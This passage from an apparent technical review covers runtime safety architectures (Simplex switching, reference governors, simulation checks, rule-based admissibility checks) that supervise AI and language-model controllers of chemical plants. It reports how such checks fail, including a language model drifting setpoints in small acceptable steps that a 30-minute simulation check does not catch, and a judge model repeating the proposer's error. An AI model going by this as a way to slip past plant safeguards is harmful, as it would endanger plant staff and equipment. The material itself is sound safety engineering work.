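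Automatic retraining is harder to accept in a plant than in these simulations. The backup's guarantee still holds after retraining because it doesn't depend on the AI controller. But the new controller may use more energy or move the valves differently from the one operators spent months learning. A plant could instead collect the rejected commands during operation, retrain offline, and test the new version before using it.

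Automatic return also needs a margin, or control will pass back and forth. Damare and colleagues return control to the AI system only if no variable could reach its limit within several intervals. For the tank, with 60-second checks and a margin of two intervals, the level must be below 3.0 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.8 m. Since nothing flows out in this example, the AI system would not regain control until someone drained the tank.

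### Checking a plan instead of a controller

Verifying a baseline controller in advance is often the hardest part of Simplex. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) note in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many studies assume a verified one. Verification methods also tend to overestimate the range of states the plant might reach, so the region from which the backup is proven to recover is too small, and the decision module switches too early. Their method starts with a small proven region and enlarges it during operation. When the AI controller heads for a state outside the region, the backup takes over and the software tries to prove that the backup could have recovered from that state too. If the proof succeeds, the decision module will allow that state next time. If it fails, the software looks for a short sequence of commands that leads from that state back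 to the proven region and adds it to the backup.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need a verified baseline controller. At every step, a decision module checks a complete sequence of commands. The AI controller proposes the first command, and an unverified planner adds commands meant to bring the plant to a state where it can stay safely forever. If the whole sequence passes, the decision module stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise it continues with the last sequence that passed.

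In the tank, a sequence might be "keep the valve at 25% for a minute, then close it and leave it closed". From a level of 2.5 m, this ends at about 2.65 m and passes. "Open fully for a minute, then close" would end above 3.1 m and fail, so the decision module would follow the stored sequence and close the valve. It does the same if the planner crashes or the check takes too long.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe stored sequence and the checks are correct. The method should suit plants that use MPC, because MPC already plans a sequence of inputs and is difficult to verify in advance. The usual MPC plan would need a different ending, though, since it normally covers a limited time and does not have to finish in a state that is safe indefinitely. The checks also rely on the same kind of plant model as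 MPC, and if both use one model, an error in it can affect both.

### Several backups

Two papers from 2026 replace the single backup with a choice of several. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calculates in advance the regions of states from which different backup controllers can recover the system under different conditions, then combines the regions that apply to current conditions. The AI controller can continue as long as at least one backup could recover the system. On a mobile robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than 10% of the control period. The robot stayed safe under injected faults.

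Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add a deadline for recovery. They require the Lyapunov function to shrink by at least a fraction $\alpha$ at every step:

$$V_{k+1} \leq (1-\alpha)\,V_k.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, $V$ falls to a quarter in 14 steps. Since $V$ depends on the square of the deviation, this roughly halves the deviation. A deadline matters in a plant where a temperature may be safe for ten minutes but ruin the product or the catalyst after an hour.

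Switching among backups can itself make a system unstable, even if each backup is stable alone. Designers therefore have to show that the energy falls at each switch, or make each backup run for a minimum time before the next one takes over. A reactor's backups could be returning to a conservative setpoint, cutting the feed, and shutting down. The decision module could then choose the mildest one that still works.

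Jäger and colleagues also compare Simplex with the alternatives. A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of replacing the controller, but near the boundary it can switch on and off rapidly and wear out the actuators. Blending the two controllers' commands moves the valves more smoothly but is harder to prove safe, because the mixture may behave like neither controller.

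### Losing the link

An AI system is probably more likely to stop responding than to send a dangerous command. The local controller detects a loss of response with a heartbeat, a signal that the AI system must renew at regular intervals. Typically, the AI system writes a number that increases every cycle, and the local controller starts a fallback if the number stops changing for a set time.

A heartbeat shows only that some software is running. If a separate program produces the heartbeat, it can continue after the model has frozen. A better design updates the heartbeat only after a new decision and includes the time of the measurements used, so that the local controller can also reject decisions based on old data. Late decisions are also a problem. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that common hardware and software for neural networks make them fast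 on average but leave response times highly variable.

The acceptable length of the timeout depends on where the decision module runs. If it runs in the tank's local controller, a broken link doesn't affect safety, because the module still checks the level every second and closes the valve at 2.94 m. If it runs on the same remote computer as the AI system and the local controller waits 30 seconds before acting on a lost heartbeat, the level can rise by 0.30 m in that time, so control would have to switch at 2.65 m.

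After a timeout, something has to replace the AI system's commands. If the AI system was only changing setpoints, the conventional loops keep running and need only a target. They can hold the last setpoint, return to a local default or take setpoints from an older optimiser, much as Google's cooling plants return to their existing rules. Holding the last setpoint disrupts the process least at first, but if an AI system raises a chilled-water setpoint to 52 °F on a cool night and then loses its connection, the building may be too warm the next afternoon. A reasonable compromise is to hold the setpoint for a limited time and then ramp it to a default.

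In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) uses the last accepted target as the fallback in a simulated distillation column. A language model proposes new composition targets every five minutes, and the column keeps its previous target if a simulation check blocks a proposal. But if the connection to the model fails, the supervisory software stops without retrying or switching to another model. That keeps the experimental data clean, but a plant would have to define how to operate after the software stops.

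Rosenthal also recommends using a linear predictive controller by default and the language model only when the plant needs a new plan. This reverses the usual Simplex arrangement, in which the AI controller runs until it has to give up control. When disturbances hit the column, the language model's total error was about ten times that of the predictive controller, but the language model did much better at reaching some new targets away from normal conditions.

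With direct actuation, holding the last command leaves the valve with no feedback. If the link fails while the tank's valve is 25% open and the level is 2.0 m, the tank overflows in less than seven minutes. Either a conventional loop or an operator has to take over the valve, or the valve has to move to a predetermined safe position.

### Handing over the valve

When a PI loop takes over a valve from an AI system, it can use the same bumpless transfer as when an operator returns it to automatic. The AI system's last command takes the place of the operator's:

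$$I = u_{\text{AI}} - b - K_p e.$$

Suppose an AI system is holding the acetone reactor's heating valve at 0.80 when the backup loop takes over, and the reactor is at 338 K with a setpoint of 336 K. With the loop's bias of 0.61 and gain of 0.030 per kelvin, the integral term starts at 0.80 − 0.61 + 0.06 = 0.25, which makes the loop's first output 0.80. If the integral term started at zero, the valve would drop to 0.55 at once.

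This works well for handing over control during planned maintenance, but it is a poor response to a dangerous command because the backup starts by repeating that command. The reactor in this example is already too hot. If the error stayed at 2 K, the loop would reduce the heating by only about 0.008 per minute and take about 23 minutes to return it to the normal 0.61. The temperature would probably rise in the meantime, making the loop respond faster, but the reactor could still leave the recoverable region during the delay.

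A plant therefore needs two kinds of handover. In a planned handover, the backup can start from the AI system's last command. In a protective handover, it should start from a command that engineers have chosen for safety, even if the valve jumps. In both cases, the proof of the recoverable region must assume the same starting command that the backup uses. For example, a proof for a backup that cuts the heating immediately does not apply to one that starts from a command of 0.80.

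Returning control to the AI system needs similar care. Sha and colleagues describe a procedure for replacing control software. The new program first receives live data, but its output is not used. Once that output settles, the manager turns the old program off and the new one on. An AI system that keeps a history of recent measurements needs a similar period to collect data after an outage, or it will make its first decisions from incomplete data.

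### When there is no automatic backup

Simplex assumes that a trusted controller exists. The distillation column at Yokkaichi had no automatic controller that worked well enough, so the fallback there is for operators to set the two valves by hand.

A human operator is poorly suited to be the baseline controller. Sha classes operators with complex software, as components that engineers cannot verify. Operators also need time to notice a problem, understand it and act. If an operator needed five minutes to close the tank's inlet valve, the level could rise by 3.0 m, and not even an empty tank would be recoverable. Slower processes leave more time, but engineers still have to know how much time the operators need.

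The operators' skill may also fade. Staff at Yokkaichi used to adjust the valves nearly 100 times a day. After more than four years of AI control, experienced staff have had far less practice and new staff may have had almost none. Operators are also likely to take over in bad conditions, because that is when an AI system is most likely to fail.

Regular manual shifts would preserve operators' skill but give up some of the savings. The simulator built to train the AI system could train operators too, though it would not reproduce every problem on the real column. Another option, where an automatic backup exists, could be to alternate between the two controllers. Luo and colleagues switched daily between the AI system and the older controller in their cooling experiments, which also showed regularly that the backup still worked.

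A PID loop that was not good enough for production at Yokkaichi might still be good enough as a baseline controller. The baseline controller would only have to keep the column safe until an operator is ready, even if it wasted steam and made product that needs reprocessing. The published accounts do not report whether anyone tested a PID loop in this role.

An existing PID loop does not automatically qualify as a baseline controller. Brandner and Lucia point out that PID control has no direct way to enforce a limit such as a maximum temperature, and depends on careful tuning to respect it. It also has difficulty with strongly nonlinear processes that never reach a steady state, such as many batch reactions. Engineers would have to establish the conditions from which the loop can recover the plant.

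### What is different about a process plant

Most of this theory comes from work on vehicles, aircraft and robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda with Simplex at the base of its run-time protection, and its main examples are self-driving cars and drones. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the idea to perception in autonomous systems. Process applications are rarer but not new. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated Simplex on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, which coats semiconductor wafers with thin films.

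Many plants change slowly, which leaves more time for computation. A check that takes a second would be too slow for a drone but fast enough for a large distillation column. However, slow plants also respond slowly to the backup. A thick-walled reactor can keep heating its contents after the steam valve closes, and a composition change may take an hour to reach the end of a column. The decision module therefore has to predict much further ahead, and model errors have more time to grow.

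Plants also have important conditions that no instrument measures continuously, such as catalyst activity, heat exchanger fouling or the amount of unreacted material in a vessel. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers know the full state of the plant, and warn that reconstructing it from past measurements is prone to error. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, notes that Simplex can protect only what the system can observe, and that a faulty sensor could have defeated an early prototype. If the tank's level sensor might read 0.1 m too low, the switching thresholds must fall from 2.35 and 2.94 m to 2.25 and 2.84 m. For an unmeasured quantity, designers must assume the worst plausible value, which can make the recoverable region very small.

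The same 2001 article by Sha anticipated part of this difficulty. According to Foo, it suggests finding the recoverable region by experiment when there is no precise model, as is typical of chemical processes. Experiments can show that the backup recovered the plant from the conditions tested, but not that it would recover it from every condition in between. Tests close to the limits are the most useful, but they are also the most dangerous to run on a real plant.

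A car can pull over and stop, but stopping a plant is expensive and not always safe. Closing the feed to a reactor does not stop the material inside from reacting, and loss of flow can overheat a heater or a catalyst bed. Shutdown and restart also put the equipment through unusual conditions and require operators to do tasks they rarely practise. If shutdown is the only backup, a cautious threshold for switching will cause some unnecessary shutdowns, and staff will be tempted to relax it. If the backup instead keeps the plant running at reduced output, unnecessary switches are less disruptive and staff have less reason to relax the threshold. A plant whose AI system only writes setpoints may already have such a backup in its conventional control loops, whereas a plant with direct actuation has to build one or keep the old loops ready to take over.

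## Checking setpoint changes before they take effect

Simplex switching takes control away from an AI system when the plant comes too close to a limit. If the plant keeps its regulatory loops, each new setpoint can also be checked before it reaches its loop, which allows earlier intervention. Range and rate limits are the simplest such checks, but they don't account for the plant's state, and a setpoint that is harmless when the plant is at rest can be dangerous when it is already moving.

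### Why a permitted range is not enough

Suppose a temperature loop responds to its setpoint as a second-order system, like a weight on a spring. Its damping ratio $\zeta$, which describes how fast oscillations die out, is 0.2. At 0 the loop would oscillate forever, and at 1 it would not overshoot. The AI system may choose any setpoint within 5 units of normal, and the temperature must stay within 8 units of normal.

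After a single step in the setpoint, the temperature overshoots by a fraction of the step equal to

$$e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}} \approx 0.53.$$

A move from 0 to 5 therefore peaks at about 7.6, and an engineer who tested the range with such steps might well approve it. But suppose the AI system moves the setpoint smoothly up and down between −5 and 5 at the loop's resonant frequency. Each swing then adds to the one before, until the temperature swings by the setpoint's amplitude times

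$$M_r = \frac{1}{2\zeta\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}} \approx 2.55.$$

That is about 12.8 units in each direction, although every setpoint was within its permitted range. Abrupt jumps between the ends of the range at the worst moments could push the temperature to about 16.

A rate limit helps only if it is strict enough. If the loop takes an hour per oscillation, the smooth movement changes the setpoint by at most about 0.52 units per minute, so a limit of 0.6 would not stop it. An AI system could produce this pattern while trying to steady the temperature if its corrections arrived slightly more than a quarter of a cycle late.

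Good tuning removes most of this problem. The reactor loop in the acetone plant overshoots by 6%, which corresponds to a damping ratio of about 0.67 and almost no amplification. But damping can change with operating conditions, as it did in simulations by Bloor and colleagues, where PID loops became unstable in a hot reactor. A check that accounts for the plant's current motion would protect the plant even when a loop is poorly damped.

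### The reference governor

A reference governor is software that sits between the source of a setpoint and the loop that receives it. ("Reference" is the control theorist's word for a setpoint.) Garone, Di Cairano and Kolmanovsky (2016), in *Reference and Command Governors for Systems with Constraints*, survey the method, which assumes that the loop is already stable. In the simplest case, a linear model describes the plant and its controller together:

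$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,v(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + D\,v(t).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant and controller, $v$ is the setpoint the loop receives, and $y$ contains every variable that has a limit, which can include valve openings and temperatures that have no loop of their own. Because $A$ includes the controller's gains, engineers have to recalculate the governor if they retune the loop.

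The governor relies on a set of pairs, each consisting of a setpoint and a plant state:

$$O_\infty = \{(v,x) : y \text{ stays within its limits forever if } v \text{ stays constant}\}.$$

If $r$ is the setpoint that the AI system requests, the governor applies

$$v(t) = v(t-1) + \kappa\,\bigl(r(t) - v(t-1)\bigr),$$

with the largest $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 that keeps the pair $(v(t), x(t))$ in the set. With $\kappa = 1$ the loop receives the request unchanged, and with $\kappa = 0$ it keeps its old setpoint.

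Suppose the temperature in the example is at rest at −5 and the AI system requests a setpoint of 5. The full step would make the temperature peak at about 10.3, above the limit of 8. The governor instead applies a setpoint of 3.5 ($\kappa \approx 0.85$), and the temperature peaks at 8. Half an oscillation after the first change, as the temperature starts to fall from its peak, the governor can raise the setpoint by the remaining 1.5 without exceeding the limit. It would reduce the oscillating requests in the same way, so the temperature would stay within 8 units whatever the AI system requested, provided the model was right.

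Keeping the old setpoint is always an option. If a pair of state and setpoint is in the set, the plant will stay within its limits for as long as the setpoint stays constant. This is still true one step later, so the new state and the old setpoint are also in the set. The engineers therefore only have to supply one acceptable setpoint at the start.

Checking infinitely many future steps is impossible, so the usual method requires the plant to come to rest inside its limits by a small margin $\epsilon$. With this condition, no new violation can occur after some finite number of steps, and the check can stop there. A setpoint at which the plant would rest exactly on a limit fails the condition, so if the AI system requests one, the governor moves towards it and stops just short.

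Disturbances and measurement errors narrow the allowed range further. If changes in the feed can move the temperature by up to 1 unit in either direction, the governor has to keep the predicted temperature within 7 units instead of 8. The guarantee then holds only for disturbances up to the assumed size.

When an AI system writes several setpoints at once, a single $\kappa$ scales all the changes together, so one dangerous request also holds back the harmless ones. A variant called the command governor avoids this by choosing the permitted combination closest to the requested one, but the calculation is harder. Governors still need little computing power compared with MPC. Garone and colleagues cite a fuel-cell governor that ran in 1.3 milliseconds on a production microcontroller and used 4 kilobytes of memory. A governor this small could run beside the loop it protects, even if the AI system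 runs in the cloud.

### Governors on process equipment

Most applications in the survey are in cars and aircraft, but the method has also been applied to process equipment. *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (Ayubirad, Akbar and Ossareh, 2025) simulates an electrolyser, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A PI loop holds the hydrogen pressure at 3.5 bar by adjusting the outflow, and the manufacturer allows 2.5 to 4.5 bar. When the electric power jumps between 3 and 14 kW, gas production changes faster than the outflow can adjust, and the pressure leaves this range.

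The governor changes the requested power only when the predicted pressure would break a limit. For this small system, the set of acceptable pairs is defined by 190 linear inequalities, which the engineers calculate in advance and the governor checks ten times a second. The governor kept the pressure within its range.

The conventional alternative is a filter that smooths every change in power. The filter has to be slow enough to make the largest possible jump safe, so it also delays small, harmless jumps. In the simulation, the plant produced more hydrogen and used less energy for auxiliary equipment with the governor than with the filter. A fixed rate limit on an AI system's setpoints has the same drawback as the filter.

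The evidence from real equipment concerns performance more than safety. Klaučo, Valo and Drgoňa (2017), in *Reflux control of a laboratory distillation column via MPC-based reference governor*, tested a reference governor on a laboratory column that separates methanol from water. A PI loop controlled the temperature at the top by moving the reflux valve, which determines how much condensed product returns to the column. Every 10 seconds, the governor predicted the column's behavior over the next five minutes and chose the setpoint that would bring the temperature closest to its target while keeping the valve within its range.

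The total error over 200 minutes was 391 with the governor and 608 with the PI loop alone. The temperature hardly overshot, and the valve came off its limit about seven minutes sooner. However, Klaučo and colleagues wanted to show that a governor can compensate for a poorly tuned PI loop, so better tuning might have achieved some of this improvement. The only limits were the valve's, which no controller could have exceeded.

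A governor could also help prevent the compressor overheating on the gas platform that Torraca Neto and colleagues simulated. The compressor temperatures would be added to $y$, and the governor would hold back any pressure setpoint predicted to push them past their limits.

These checks depend on the model staying accurate, but the plant changes as catalysts age and heat exchangers foul. If engineers or software update the model to follow these changes, the old setpoint is no longer guaranteed to remain acceptable. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) points out this problem and develops an "unrestricted" governor for this case. The same problem arises, but is harder to notice, when the plant changes and nobody updates the model. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) belongs to a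 line of work that builds governors from recorded inputs and outputs. This avoids deriving a physical model, but the records must still represent the current plant.

### Simulating a proposal

For a strongly nonlinear plant, the governor can simulate the response to a candidate setpoint and check for constraint violations, because no short list of inequalities describes the acceptable pairs of plant state and setpoint. If the full request fails, the governor tries a point halfway between the old setpoint and the request, then keeps halving the interval. Ten further simulations locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the requested change.

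The simulation has to run long enough to include late violations. If it stops after 30 minutes, it will miss one in the 31st. One solution is to track a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that also describes recoverable regions, and stop the simulation once its value is too low for the simulated plant to reach a limit.

Recent experiments with language models use simpler checks that accept or reject the whole proposal. Alhazmi simulates the next six hours with a plant model that omits the true disturbance, and compares the proposed action with holding the current settings. This comparison is useful when the plant is already in trouble, because every option may break a limit and the best one may still be worth taking. Rosenthal tests each proposal against fixed limits, and reports in unusual detail what the test caught, missed and blocked unnecessarily.

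### A language model on a distillation column

Rosenthal's experiment uses Column A, a standard simulation of a 40-stage distillation column that separates two substances. The operator specifies that the lighter substance make up 99% of the top product and 1% of the bottom product. These two compositions are hard to control together because closing one composition loop cuts the effect of the other loop's input on that loop's output to about 1/36 of its original size.

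Every five minutes, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, receives the compositions, valve positions and feed conditions and proposes a target for each product. Simple rules reject physically impossible proposals, and a rate limiter smooths the accepted ones. The language model never commands a valve. Rosenthal compares four configurations on the same simulated column:

- PID controllers with fixed targets
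- a linear MPC with fixed targets
- the language model choosing targets for the MPC
- the same, with a simulation check on each proposal

The check copies the state of the column, applies the proposed targets to the copy and simulates the next 30 minutes with the feed held constant. It then tests nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the liquid in the condenser and reboiler, the physical limits on compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators. If any constraint fails, the column receives the last accepted targets instead, and the software records the margin on all nine. The check also blocks the proposed targets if the simulation fails.

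This is a favourable test of the check, because the copy has the same equations and state as the simulated plant. On a real column, the model would be approximate, and some composition values would be estimates or arrive late from an analyser.

### Better at new targets, worse at disturbances

Rosenthal tested the language model without the check at 16 combinations of feed rate and composition. In one task, the column started away from its targets and had to reach them. In the other, it started on target and had to stay there when the feed changed. The comparison uses the 95th percentile of the total error, so it describes the worse runs.

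When reaching new targets, the language model's error was 0.35 times that of the MPC with fixed targets (0.36 at the upper confidence bound). When rejecting disturbances, its error was about 10 times the MPC's (16 at the upper bound). A linear MPC approximates the column around one operating point. This approximation works well for small disturbances near that point but can be poor when the column is far from its targets.

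About 416 of the 800 runs in which the column had to reach new targets broke down, so the ratio probably describes mainly the runs that finished. Rosenthal also did not compare the language model with a nonlinear MPC or one that switches models between operating points, and either might have narrowed its lead.

A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, finished only 33 of 800 runs in that task, too few to confirm the advantage. In tests with this model, the MPC was again better at rejecting disturbances, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. The factor of 10 is therefore specific to one language model and its instructions.

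In a side experiment without the MPC, the language model wrote targets directly to the PID controllers. The table gives the total error at the normal operating point, with no check on the model's proposals. Lower values are better.

| Change in the feed | PID, fixed targets | MPC, fixed targets | Language model with MPC | Language model with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow +20% | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
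| Flow −20% | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| Composition +10% | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| Composition −10% | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

The language model made the PID controllers perform worse in every case. With the MPC, it did better than fixed targets in one of four cases.

### Drift in acceptable steps

The worst runs occurred because the language model took a disturbed composition as its new target. It did this in about half the runs at two of the operating points, after a 20% increase in feed flow moved the compositions away from the specification. The column then settled around the new target or drifted a little further, and the language model moved the target again to match. In one unchecked run, the lighter substance rose to 69% of the bottom product, when it should have been 1%.

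The simulation check could not detect the start of this drift. Each early proposal was close to the column's present state, so the simulated column stayed steady for 30 minutes and all nine margins were positive. The danger came from the later proposals, which the simulation did not include. Simulating for longer would not have helped, because the column could hold each slightly worse target indefinitely. Koelemij warned of the same pattern in a compromised AI system, but here it arose without any attacker.

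The check intervened once the drift brought the column close to a limit. By then the last accepted target had drifted too, so substituting it held the column well away from the specification. The check limited the damage, but none of the runs Rosenthal examined, with or without the check, returned to within 0.001 of the specification in the 60 minutes simulated.

In an early evaluation, the check also blocked some attempts to recover. The language model proposed returning the target directly to the specification, but the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow, so the column stayed at the drifted target. This accounted for 7 of 48 blocks at the two operating points. It may be rare, since it did not recur among 47 blocks in the later, larger evaluation. A reference governor would have tried part of the move before rejecting it, but nobody tested whether a smaller step would have passed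 the check.

Despite these weaknesses, the check greatly reduced the error caused by drift. At the two operating points, the 95th percentile of the error fell from 11.46 to 0.77 and from 9.48 to 0.60. The medians fell from 6.40 and 2.41 to about 0.5.

A clearer instruction worked even better. The original prompt didn't define the error that the language model had to minimise, so minimising it could mean holding the specification or keeping the target close to the plant. Rosenthal added one line to clarify this. The number of drifting runs fell from six in ten to none at the operating point with the worst drift, and from five in ten to none at the other. The median error at the first point fell to 0.13. Rosenthal tried this with only one language model and one disturbance, but the result suggests that part of the tenfold error came from the wording of the prompt.

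A plant shouldn't rely on wording alone, because another language model may respond differently to the same sentence. A direct safeguard would limit how far a setpoint may move in total from the operator's specification, or how long it may differ from that specification without approval. Another would simulate the AI system's next several decisions and the plant's response to them. That would be slow with a language model, and its decisions in the simulation might differ from the ones it makes later.

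### A target on the limit

The check tested 1,839 proposals across 200 runs in the larger evaluation and blocked 590, mostly for reasons unrelated to drift. In 534 of the blocked cases, the predicted purity of the top product exceeded its upper limit of 99%, which was also the operator's specification. After most disturbances, the MPC settled 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above the target, which is excellent control, but the check treated this small excess as a violation.

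In three of the five test scenarios at the normal operating point, the column accepted the first target in each run, and the check then blocked all eleven later proposals. The language model therefore had no further influence, and repeated runs gave identical results. In 221 cases, the check replaced a rejected specification with the same specification, which had just failed the test meant to ensure it was safe.

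At another operating point, with low feed flow, the check made the column impossible to run. The simulated purity exceeded the limit within the first six seconds, before any disturbance, and there was no earlier target to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended at the first decision. Without the check, the language model had controlled the column well under these feed conditions. One run under other conditions, with no disturbance, also ended at its first decision, in that case because the language model's first proposal was bad.

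In the other 318 blocks, the check replaced a target that differed from the specification with the specification itself. Rosenthal counts these as corrections of harmful proposals, and the errors support this. For example, when feed flow fell by 20% at the normal operating point, the error was 0.198 without the check and 0.061 with it. But only 56 of the 590 blocks had a cause other than the upper purity limit, so more than 260 of the 318 useful corrections came from the same overlap between limit and target, which was unrelated to whether the proposed target was bad.

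Rosenthal also reports that the check caught every violation, which means only that the blocks matched the recorded margins. The early steps of the drift do not count as failures by this measure, because none of them broke a constraint within 30 minutes.

### Setting targets and limits together

Rosenthal first recommends keeping operating targets strictly inside the limits, with a gap based on how far the plant normally settles from its target. The largest settling error in this column was 0.063 percentage points, so the 0.1-point gap between a target of 98.9% and a limit of 99% would be enough. If customers require 99%, the limit has to move up instead. Rosenthal has not tested this change, but the margin $\epsilon$ in reference governors serves the same purpose.

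Engineers should also ask whether each limit concerns safety. A top product slightly purer than 99% wastes energy but is unlikely to endanger anyone. Violating a product quality limit could trigger a warning or a gradual correction, and only limits whose violation could cause harm would block a proposal outright. Garone and colleagues describe a governor that makes a similar distinction, always enforcing hard limits but relaxing soft ones in order of priority.

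Adding a gap would remove most of the unnecessary blocks, but probably also many of the accidental corrections, so more of the language model's poor targets would reach the column. A plant that widens the gap therefore needs another way to keep the AI system close to the specification, such as the limit on total movement.

Engineers should also check the fallback target, which replaces a rejected proposal. They can approve a default target before the AI system starts, so that a bad first proposal does not end the run. They can also have the check simulate both the proposal and the fallback. If both fail, the plant should take whichever action leads to the smaller violation, or hand over to a backup, instead of assuming that the last accepted target is still safe. Rosenthal suggests judging a brief overshoot after a setpoint change over the time the plant needs to settle.

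Simulation checks are easier to build for setpoint changes than for direct actuation, because the simulation can rely on the stable control loop that follows the setpoint. With direct actuation, the check has to include whatever controller will move the valve next.

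## Supervisory AI during equipment failures

Checking setpoints helps only if the control loops can carry out the approved ones. When a pump trips or a condenser loses its cooling, a loop may be unable to respond, and a supervisory AI has to keep the plant running some other way. In their *OperAItor* experiment of November 2026, Vyas and Mercangöz tested how well language models do this under 20 combinations of faults in the simulated acetone plant.

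### The plant and its faults

The liquid from the reactor goes to a ten-tray column, which separates the acetone from the unreacted isopropanol. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom of the column. The vapour rises, condenses against cooling water and collects in a reflux drum. One pump returns liquid from the drum to the column as reflux, and another sends the rest out as product.

The plant has eight PI loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. An active safety function overrides both the loops and the AI agent, though a fault can keep the equipment from responding. Six of the safety functions stop the plant. The other five intervene but let it continue, so a run without a stop may still have placed a demand on the safety system.

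The experiment uses ten kinds of fault. Four are trips of pumps that have a working standby. The other six are a reactor outlet valve that passes at most 20% of its design flow, a hydrogen vent that opens at most 20%, a reactor heater stuck at full output, a reactor pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low, a condenser that loses 80% of its effectiveness, and a reflux drum that leaks 100 kmol per hour. Half of the scenarios have one fault, and half combine two or three.

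Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The earliest stop came seven minutes after the first fault and the latest after about three hours. In the other two scenarios, the restricted outlet and the stuck heater, safety functions intervened without stopping the plant. In the 18 scenarios that ended in a stop, each fault lasted until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped without an agent, and then disappeared as if someone had repaired it. The agent therefore had to keep the plant running until the repair and through the recovery.

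### From a fault to a command

A statistical monitor compares 42 measurements and controller outputs with normal operation. A diagnosis step ranks the likely faults, and a database of the plant's equipment, alarms and safety functions supplies related information. The language model then proposes up to three commands, of five permitted types:

- change the setpoint of one of the eight loops, within its range
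- change the feed rate
- start a standby pump
- request an auxiliary operation, such as emergency cooling or hydrogen blowdown
- take no action

A rule-based diagnostic method ranked a real fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios and among its top three in all 20.

If the reflux pump trips, the top-temperature loop can increase its reflux demand, but the flow stays at zero and the column's bottom tray runs low within seven minutes. Starting the standby pump restores the flow, and the loop can continue with its old setpoint.

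### Five ways to check a proposal

Every proposal must first be executable, meaning that it names real equipment and stays within the permitted ranges. In the simplest configuration, the first executable proposal goes straight to the plant. In the second configuration, another call to the same language model checks whether the proposal suits the fault and is safe.

The third configuration copies the plant's state, simulates the next 30 minutes and looks for a proposal that restores normal operation. If none does, it can still send the best partial remedy, provided the simulation shows an improvement over doing nothing.

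The fourth uses rule-based admissibility checks, which Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *ADMITBench*. The language model must submit a structured record with each proposal. The rules check that the record is complete, that trusted measurements support it, that it identifies the hazard, and that the agent has the authority to act and has followed the required procedure. Opening the blowdown valve, for example, requires evidence about the pressure and a recovery plan. A proposal that fails any one check is rejected. Misra and colleagues stress that passing does not certify a proposal as safe.

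The fifth adds a 30-minute simulation to these rules. It rejects a proposal that would cross a protective limit, or that would reduce the plant's smallest safety margin by more than 0.2 compared with no action. For a variable $s$ with an upper limit $L$, the margin is

$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{nom}}},$$

which is 1 at the normal value $s_{\text{nom}}$ and 0 at the limit. A reactor at 340 K, with its limit at 348 K and its normal temperature at 335.74 K, has a margin of 0.65. In normal operation this check would therefore reject the highest setpoint that the range check permits.

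The agent gets up to four attempts per decision, with feedback after each rejection. If all four fail, the judge and both rule-based configurations send no new command.

### Results by model and check

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. In the first row, the agent could decide every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other rows, it decided once per fault episode, and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

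| Language model | No check | Second model as judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Agents whose decisions were validated reduced the number of stops from 18 to between five and eight when GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral decided once per episode. The same three models had seven stops each when the only check was whether their decisions could be executed, so most of the improvement came from having an agent, not from the additional validation. Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

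Checks made more difference when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, perhaps because a model that acts more often has more chances to do harm. The two schedules also used different diagnosis methods, so the experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, benefited most from the rules, which cut its stops from 13 to 7. The rules seem to have helped mainly by getting it to act. In the four scenarios with a single pump trip, the unchecked model did nothing, but with the rules it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The structured record and the feedback on rejected attempts may have helped it produce a usable command. Vyas and Mercangöz note that they did not test this effect separately from the rules or from differences in planning.

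The judge made Llama's results worse, with 15 stops. A model that reviews its own proposal may well repeat the mistake that produced it.

Simulation did not do best, even though it used a perfect copy of the plant. It could only choose among the language model's proposals, and it looked only 30 minutes ahead in scenarios that could take three hours to go wrong. The standard of full recovery was also strict. On the repeated schedule, the agent accepted the first proposal as achieving full recovery in only 3% of decisions, so it relied heavily on revisions and partial remedies.

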